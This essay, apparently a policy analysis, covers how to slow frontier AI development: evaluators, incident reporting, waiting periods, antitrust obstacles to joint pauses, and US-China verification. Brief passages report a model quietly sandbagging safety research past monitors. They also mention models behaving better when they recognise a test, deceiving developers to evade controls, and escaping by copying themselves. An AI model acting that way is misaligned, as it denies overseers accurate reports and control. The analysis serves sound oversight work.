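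Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

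Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator something the evaluator needs. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they say, as the three feared in a letter about the dismissals. California's law protects certain reports to officials and managers, but not everyday conversations with a private evaluator. A federal law requiring embedded evaluators would also need to specify what staff may tell them. Otherwise, that would depend on each company's secrecy rules.

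### Incidents that nobody notices

Incident reports can reveal problems that tests and evaluators missed, but only if the law counts those problems as incidents. OpenAI's plan covers critical incidents with deployed models. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a narrow reading of the plan would exclude the best-known incident of the year. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Amodei would apply the reporting duty to new frontier models from the start of training or internal use, which would make it harder to exclude an incident on the grounds that it happened in a laboratory.

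A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the message board for months. In November, it reported that a model had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's training delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many were probably minor, but a company can apparently find a lot when it moves people from building models to checking them. A law that punished companies for every incident they disclosed would give them less reason to look. Fining them for hiding incidents instead would avoid this.

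### A test rewards passing it

Tests before release have a different problem, because developers respond to the results. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them without failing any safe ones. If developers discard those nine, 91 models reach the market and one of them is dangerous. But developers will usually retrain a model that fails. If retraining removes the danger from five of the nine and only teaches the other four to pass, all 100 models pass the test and reach the market. Five of them are dangerous, including the one the test missed at first.

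This risk grows if models can recognise a test and behave better during it, a possibility that Anthropic lists among its limitations. Testers can keep some tests secret and, before retesting a model that failed, ask the developer to explain why it failed. Embedded evaluators could also report how many times the developer retrained the model and what it changed, which an outside tester can't easily see.

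The capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update. On METR's newer set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now complete about half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Testers have to pay skilled people to spend several working days on such a task to learn how hard it is. By the time they have built a large enough collection, a newer model may be able to complete the tasks easily. Open-ended work, such as choosing what to research, often has no correct answer to check against.

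A test at release can also miss how fast the field is moving. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. With internal models included, the data show continuing acceleration, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this with regular assessments of internal models, but those would have no power to stop anything either.

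### A cap on assessed risk

A government could cap the danger a model poses instead of limiting particular abilities. Assessors would estimate the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, and the developer could go ahead only if the estimate was below the cap. Unlike a fixed list of tests, this lets developers find the cheapest way to lower the risk and lets assessors consider dangers that nobody had listed.

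A cap on each model's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If every model may carry a 1 percent risk and a developer builds six a year, its risks add up to about 6 percent a year. Three such developers would together create a risk of nearly 17 percent a year. An annual cap for the whole industry would limit the total, but a regulator would then have to divide the permitted risk among competitors, who would each have a reason to ask for more.

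The estimates are also much less precise than a cap requires. Assessors can't directly observe a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so they have to combine test results with judgement, and careful assessors will disagree. If three of them put the risk at 0.8, 1.5 and 2 percent, a developer that can choose its assessor can hire the first and pass a 1 percent cap. In OpenAI's plan, developers hire their own annual auditors. For a cap, the regulator would need to assign the assessors or average several estimates.

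A cap could still be useful even if it prevented only the most obvious gambles. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that a government cap would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A 40 percent risk is still enormous, but the reduction is larger than most other guardrails could plausibly achieve just by producing information.

### Limiting speed directly

A developer could publish every report, pass every test and welcome every evaluator while building models as fast as it can. If the safeguards make each model safer, the developer may even build faster, as developers do in Gan's race model. Amodei's last two principles address this by limiting the speed of development.

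The limit on automated research would come when more than one developer depends on such research. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a waiting period could work. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety tests, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of its exact weights and then wait, at first for 10 days and perhaps eventually for 90. The fingerprint fixes the date and lets the auditor confirm later that the developer tested the same model it went on to use. In an emergency, the auditor could release one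 checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as stopping another model that is already doing damage.

annawang's rule would require a wait for a model that is substantially more capable than the last model that completed one. Small improvements would therefore add up until they triggered a wait. If the law instead compared each model only with the one just before it, a developer could avoid every wait by taking many small steps.

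annawang would let developers go on training the next version while they wait. Stopping them would give them a reason to save fewer versions for testing. The rule therefore leaves much of the work of building a stronger model untouched.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the forecast, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable, though the exact numbers depend on an uncertain forecast.

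Four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing can provide. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months for each model. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule that would allow only AI at least nine months old to help with AI research. That would slow the field more and give developers a stronger reason to cheat. An embedded evaluator with access to usage records could catch the simplest kind of cheating, where researchers use the new model anyway.

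Amodei's fifth principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, whatever the source of the progress. It needs a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate, and such measures are becoming harder to find. Computing power is easier to measure, but even a large cut gained little time in Gan's scenario, and developers can also improve their methods without using more of it. A practical limit would probably have to combine restrictions on computing power, waiting periods and evaluators who can tell whether the pace has really changed.

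### Banks and aircraft

Banking supervision is the closest existing parallel to embedded evaluators. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks. Unlike METR, these examiners have legal authority to see confidential records and order changes. Banks must also hold enough capital to absorb losses, so depositors won't necessarily lose their money if examiners make a mistake.

Access and legal power have not always been enough for supervisors to prevent a collapse. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. AI companies change much faster than banks, and so far nobody has to obey the evaluators who examine them.

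The comparison with banks fails in other ways too. Examiners can measure a bank's losses in dollars and study hundreds of earlier failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or an agreed unit for measuring the danger. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the government took it over within a day and guaranteed its deposits over the weekend. No authority could take control like that of a model that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

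Aircraft certification, the example Amodei used in June, resembles mandatory testing with the power to block. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until regulators approve its design, and they can ground it later if a fault appears. This process went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification work and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

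Such a correction is possible because there is time after one crash to ground the other planes. It also helps that engineers know from physics roughly how a wing will behave, and that it behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. AI developers, by contrast, don't design a model's abilities part by part, and the model may act differently during a test. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, and newer models overtake a frontier model much sooner than that.

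An aviation-style test for AI would have to come before internal use, as Amodei now proposes, and in some cases before training ends. This is because a model can escape from a test or help build a stronger successor before it has any customers. For an airliner, a check before the first passenger flight is early enough, because the plane doesn't endanger the public while it is still in the factory.

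## May rival companies agree to slow down, and whom would it benefit?

Until a law requires tests before internal use, companies A and B could agree to run them and wait three months. Each would be $1 billion better off. But competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from making deals like this. If a town's bakers agree to bake less bread, their customers pay more for it. Courts may be just as suspicious of an agreement to release fewer AI models or release them later.

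The law matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise needs enforcement. A court could enforce the promise by making a company that released early pay for its rival's $3 billion loss, which is more than the $2 billion the company gained by releasing early. But courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, and customers could sue both companies for making one.

### Why an agreement to delay is suspect

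In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

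Arguing that the pause makes people safer might not help the companies. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. Even so, the companies would risk years of litigation and damages worth three times the plaintiffs' losses.

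EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Companies can escape the ban if they prove that their agreement brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves some competition. In 2000, the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, largely because buyers would save electricity and pollution would fall. An agreement to withhold a product can therefore be legal in Europe. But A and B would have to rely on estimates of catastrophic risk that experts dispute, rather than on something as easy to measure as a washing machine's electricity use.

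### Findings, standards and dates

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about dangerous faults and how to fix them | Low | Discussing prices, customers or release plans |
| Set a common test or safety standard | Usually low | Using the standard to exclude rivals, or agreeing not to exceed it |
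| Hire the same auditor and pause if it finds a danger | Substantial | Making one company's failed test stop the others |
| Agree on release dates or the speed of development | High | Firm commitments and penalties for breaking them |

A common standard can turn into an agreement to do no more than the minimum. In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had used technical meetings to agree not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the agreement. If AI companies agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard, they would end the competition on safety that Amodei calls a "race to the top".

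The legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied such cooperation in 2021, mainly under EU law, and argued that careful design could avoid many of the conflicts with competition law. The EU issued more detailed guidelines on standards and information sharing in 2023. The American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for public comments on replacements.

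Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even low-risk cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helps its members share safety information. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony to support an antitrust exemption that its authors helped develop. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, so changing the law might achieve less than they hope.

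### Pausing after a failed test

The best-developed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

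In the loosest version of a slowdown, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk there because the companies have not agreed to anything. A formal agreement is much riskier, and a pause run by a shared auditor falls in between. Firm commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

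Under Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal, companies pause after a model fails a test, so they can point to a specific danger. Many of the 2026 proposals would slow development before any particular model has failed. That is harder to defend in court, but waiting for a failed test may mean acting too late.

Companies can also slow down without agreeing to. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm watches its rival and holds back only as long as the rival does. This can be legal if each firm decides alone, but public statements can make independent decisions look like a deal. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers point to Amodei's September essay and the approving replies from other executives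 the same day. They argue that a slower pace would give paying users less for their money.

The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down alone and that the companies are free to ask for regulation. The executives' replies set no dates or limits, so they look like weak evidence of an agreement. But even a weak case can make the companies' lawyers more cautious about the next conversation.

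### The request for permission

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. Both could be right, because OpenAI can let in outside evaluators without permission, but agreeing with rivals to limit the pace of development is much riskier.

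The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, as his personal opinion, that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were asking for protection from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

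Congress is divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

### Four legal routes

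Congress could pass an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including loss of control and dangerous forms of automated AI research. It would also let them agree to delay training, use or release. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the planned restriction. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce such risks.

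The bill has some useful protections, such as letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop even a well-meant agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger. But companies would only have to give notice, not wait for approval, and the notice would stay secret. The exemption has no expiry date. Its explicit ban on price-fixing applies only to the part on sharing information, though a delay that served to raise prices would fail the "exclusive purpose" test. Supporters cite a 2015 cybersecurity law as a precedent, but that law protects sharing information and assistance, which is much less risky than a joint delay.

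The American government could instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials supervise agreements between competitors and protect the participants from antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Attorney General must find that no less restrictive agreement would work, and each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. But Congress designed the act mainly to increase supplies, so using it to slow an industry down would invite a legal challenge. Officials' informal approval doesn't protect companies from antitrust claims, as the Supreme Court made clear in a 1940 case about oil companies. The White House Accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if they later agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

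Advance clearance is a third route. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC whether it would challenge a plan, but an answer often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The European Commission can also give informal guidance on new questions. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance or prompt answers from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, but an industry seeking special treatment would hardly have wanted these answers. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the dispute suggests.

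A law that limited every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would also be safer than an exemption, because a company that prefers to race could refuse to join a voluntary slowdown. American antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby the government together for such a limit.

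### Who would gain from a slower race?

Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis, because A and B might want to slow down even if their models were perfectly safe. Suppose the delay still cost each company $1 billion in postponed sales but saved it $2 billion on computing power, salaries and customer discounts. Each would come out $1 billion ahead, as in the original example, but no one would be safer.

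In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies call for restraint because they want to get rid of competitors. He says they lose money on every new customer, and even more with each generation of models, and can't make it expensive for customers to switch to a rival. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he adds that the American companies also want protection from China, and that claiming to fear their own products gives them a convenient argument for it.

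Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Amodei's concern genuine. But he thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, because the company was winning the race and preparing to go public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Karpf argues that all three steps of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

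Karpf's main worry is that the industry would control the people who evaluate it. Embedded evaluators would have the same skills as the employees around them but might earn far less, so they would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were examining. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He thinks evaluators need the legal backing that bank examiners have.

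EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a voluntary slowdown could also benefit the leading AI companies by delaying stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The leading companies would have time to recoup their spending, and a respectable explanation if progress stalled.

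The evidence for these motives is mixed. Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row before Amodei's essay. This weakens the idea that it needed a moratorium to survive, though Doctorow distrusts the industry's accounts. METR's finding that progress has accelerated makes it unlikely that the companies are hiding a stall. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public this year while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but Anthropic went ahead.

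Karpf's worry about the referee is better supported, given Anthropic's redactions, though METR still criticised the company's risk report. Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and Amodei's November proposals went further.

### A selfish motive and a real danger

A slowdown could help the leading AI companies and also prevent a disaster, just as a law requiring seat belts brings profits to the companies that make them and still saves lives. Whether AI is dangerous depends on evidence about AI, which people without a stake in these companies can also judge.

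*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had those companies, when they had no market position to protect.

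This is good evidence that the concern did not begin as a business strategy. It is much weaker evidence on whether the companies' preferred remedy is good, because the survey figures cover the danger and research priorities, not permission for rivals to cooperate. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, wants Congress to act and considers self-regulation by big technology companies a proven failure (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse but still propose structured talks on safety. Both positions are consistent with taking the danger seriously.

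### Making a slowdown harder to abuse

The companies' motives matter most in deciding who should control a slowdown. A regulator could decide when it starts and ends, using evidence from evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay. A levy on all developers could fund salaries high enough to attract expert evaluators. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a company they had examined, which would address Karpf's worry about jobs.

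Permission could also expire after, say, six months unless the regulator found that the danger remained. This would stop a temporary pause from becoming a permanent division of the market. But if companies knew exactly when the pause would end, they might spend the last weeks preparing to race, since they would have no further cooperation to lose. A real possibility of renewal would weaken that incentive.

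New competitors need room to catch up. Suppose company A's models can handle tasks that take a person 30 hours, and a newcomer's can handle 10-hour tasks. If every company may double that length only once a year, A keeps its threefold lead. If nobody may exceed 30 hours until safeguards improve, the newcomer can draw level, as the lagging firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Because such a cap protects a lead poorly, a leading company that accepts it gives better evidence of good faith. But the cap may also bring more companies to the frontier, which could add to the danger.

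Finally, the regulator could require companies to put whatever they save during a slowdown into safety research. In the example with perfectly safe models, A and B would lose the $2 billion that made the delay attractive, and each would still bear the $1 billion cost of postponed sales. They would have a financial reason to agree only if they believed waiting would make a disaster less likely.

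## Can the United States and China keep to a common limit?

An American regulator could decide when a slowdown starts and ends for American companies, but it would have no power over developers in China. If those developers did not slow down, a limit meant to make AI safer might only change who builds the most dangerous systems. A limit on the whole frontier therefore needs an agreement between the two governments, or some other reason for each to hold back.

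### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the argument for a race between states to four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI before its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
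4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, restraint is dangerous unless the rival is bound too. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is also responsible for economic relations with China, has similarly called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, according to a June report (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

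Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a state that will keep developing AI whatever the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list five catastrophic dangers, and aligning AI would remove only one of them. The others include a preventive war and the misuse of AI by whoever controls it. Laws and treaties might prevent these, but they take time to negotiate.

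They also think winning is worth less than it seems. A decisive advantage may require a very large lead, and a large lead is hard to keep. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a small lead could still grow into a large one before anyone stole the weights. But faster improvement would also make it more likely that no state controlled the result.

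Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument by assigning each outcome a value. In the view of racing's supporters, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if it alone holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a joint race to 1 and of racing alone to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these values, racing still brings the same result as holding back if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races, so a government that feared its rival might race would race too. Their argument works only if joint restraint is worth more than racing alone. They do expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as shared safety research. If these raised the value of joint restraint to 4, the states would be in an assurance game, and each should hold back if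 it thought the other more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

The danger can also turn one game into the other. Suppose each state values winning the race safely at 100, losing to a successful rival at −100, and a catastrophe at −1,000. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if at least one state races, and the two are equally likely to win if both race.

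| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −280, China −120 |
| **US races** | US −120, China −280 | US −200, China −200 |

This is an assurance game. Racing alone brings a state an expected loss of 120, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. Each should hold back if it is more than 40 percent confident that the other will. If the chance of a catastrophe were only 5 percent, racing alone would bring an expected gain of 45, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one type to the other when the chance of a catastrophe is about 9 percent, because the expected loss from a catastrophe then equals the expected gain from winning.

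How much a state fears losing the race doesn't affect that 9 percent, which depends only on how racing alone compares with nobody racing. But the more a state fears losing, the more confident it must be that the other will keep to the limit. If the harm from losing were 500 instead of 100, each state would need to be 67 percent confident.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result with a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so each player counts the loss whether it races or holds back, and the loss cancels out of the comparison. In the table, if China is certain to race, the US loses 200 by racing and 280 by holding back. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the US would lose 2,000 by racing and 2,080 by holding back. Racing is better by 80 in both cases,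 so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

This result depends on the rival racing whatever happens. Tan assumes that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. The same numbers can produce either result. If the US thinks China might hold back, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier to justify. With a loss of 10,000, the US needs to be only 4 percent confident that China will hold back, instead of 40 percent.

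The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds no danger. If two racing states brought a 30 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20, the US would lose 300 by joining the race and 280 by staying out. It would then do better to hold back even if China was certain to race. A second project would have its own models, its own accidents and its own weights that could be stolen, so it probably does add some danger, and Tan's result looks too pessimistic for states that take the risk seriously. His claim that smaller disasters would not slow the race is doubtful for the same reason, since a disaster that persuaded both governments that the danger was 20 percent rather than 5 would change the payoffs.

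Tan's remedy of sharing the prize also applies to states. If both sides could trust the winner to split its gains equally, neither would have a reason to get there first. But a state with a decisive advantage could break that promise, and nobody could force it to share.

Much depends on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no true race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent assessments, and a secret programme might leave little public trace. But if they are right, American leaders who treat the race as inevitable may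 help to start it, since Chinese leaders can also read statements like Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the 2026 paper quotes.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that doesn't trust its rival could threaten to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states already have the means to do this. If one state began a project that might let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage it covertly, then attack its computers openly and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They say this threat would deter states from starting such a project, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

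The threat of sabotage can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail. In the example with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a state expected to gain 45 by racing alone. If it would instead lose 30 when its half-finished project was sabotaged, a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage would reduce its expected gain to zero. Sabotage also requires no treaty or inspectors, and it works against a state that would have broken an agreement.

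But sabotage usually delays a programme without ending it. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel probably built, wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. AI may be even harder to hold back through sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and methods would keep improving until a state could go beyond the current frontier without a large data centre.

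Their greater worry is war. As AI companies improve their defences, perhaps with help from AI, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was going on inside. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become intolerable.

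The doctrine also works only if both sides believe in it. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an industrial technology, they won't expect an attack on a large training run, and they would see one as unprovoked aggression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous. They think deterrence is mainly useful for temporarily slowing AI development when a disaster or a rival's decisive advantage seems close. The time gained would help most if the two states used it to negotiate a safer arrangement.

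### What inspectors could count

An agreement would be safer than a standoff if each side could verify the other's compliance. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. Inspectors would therefore do better to start with the equipment.

The most advanced AI chips are a good place to start verifying a common limit, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is still where its owner says it is. The largest gap in such a register would be chips made in China, since inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

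Large data centres are also hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and heat.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes a way to check:

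- Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
- The developer hands over a record of the whole training run, divided into short segments.
- Inspectors repeat some segments, chosen at random, and check that the results match the record and the fingerprints.

Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, 30 random checks would expose it 96 percent of the time. But the checks involve some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so both states would have to trust the computers that inspectors used to run the checks.

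Other activities are much harder to check. A copied model fits on a few storage drives, and a new training method may exist only in a researcher's notes. Inspectors can restrict the connections between groups of chips, which hinders conventional training more than it hinders running models for customers. But in newer training methods, much of the time goes to generating and grading the model's own answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

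Automated AI research also looks like ordinary use from outside the company doing it. The AI Futures Project's proposal to allow only models at least nine months old to help with research would therefore be harder to apply between countries than inside one. An evaluator embedded at an American company can examine its usage records. Between countries, a Chinese inspector would need similar access to OpenAI, and an American inspector to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, which neither government is likely to agree to soon.

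A limit based on hardware also weakens over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would need about 1,400 in three years. Those chips would draw 2 megawatts, no more than a large hospital, and would be much easier to hide.

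Treaty drafts try to deal with this by setting very low limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so small groups of undeclared chips would pose little danger. But such a low limit would bring universities and ordinary businesses under inspection, and the draft also has to restrict research into better methods. A limit at today's frontier would affect far fewer people, but anyone who cheated would be much closer to a dangerous system.

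How strict a common limit must be depends on how quickly each country can detect and respond to the other's violations. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called any agreement around superintelligence extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. If inspectors need two months to confirm a violation and the other country needs one more to respond, the agreement can hold when a violator needs six months to gain a decisive lead, but not when it needs two. Automated research shortens the time a violator needs, so a limit that inspectors could enforce this year may be too loose in two years.

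### Do export controls buy time or destroy trust?

The United States already uses export controls to limit China's computing power without China's consent. Supporters say the controls widen the American lead, which gives American developers time to be careful. Suppose the lead is six months and both countries move at the same speed. American developers can then pause for six months before China catches up. If controls halve China's speed for a year, the lead grows to twelve months of work, and China would need two years at half speed to catch up during an American pause.

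Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced that Chinese companies can buy under licence. They could still rent better chips in other countries until the Commerce Department extended its restrictions in November, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

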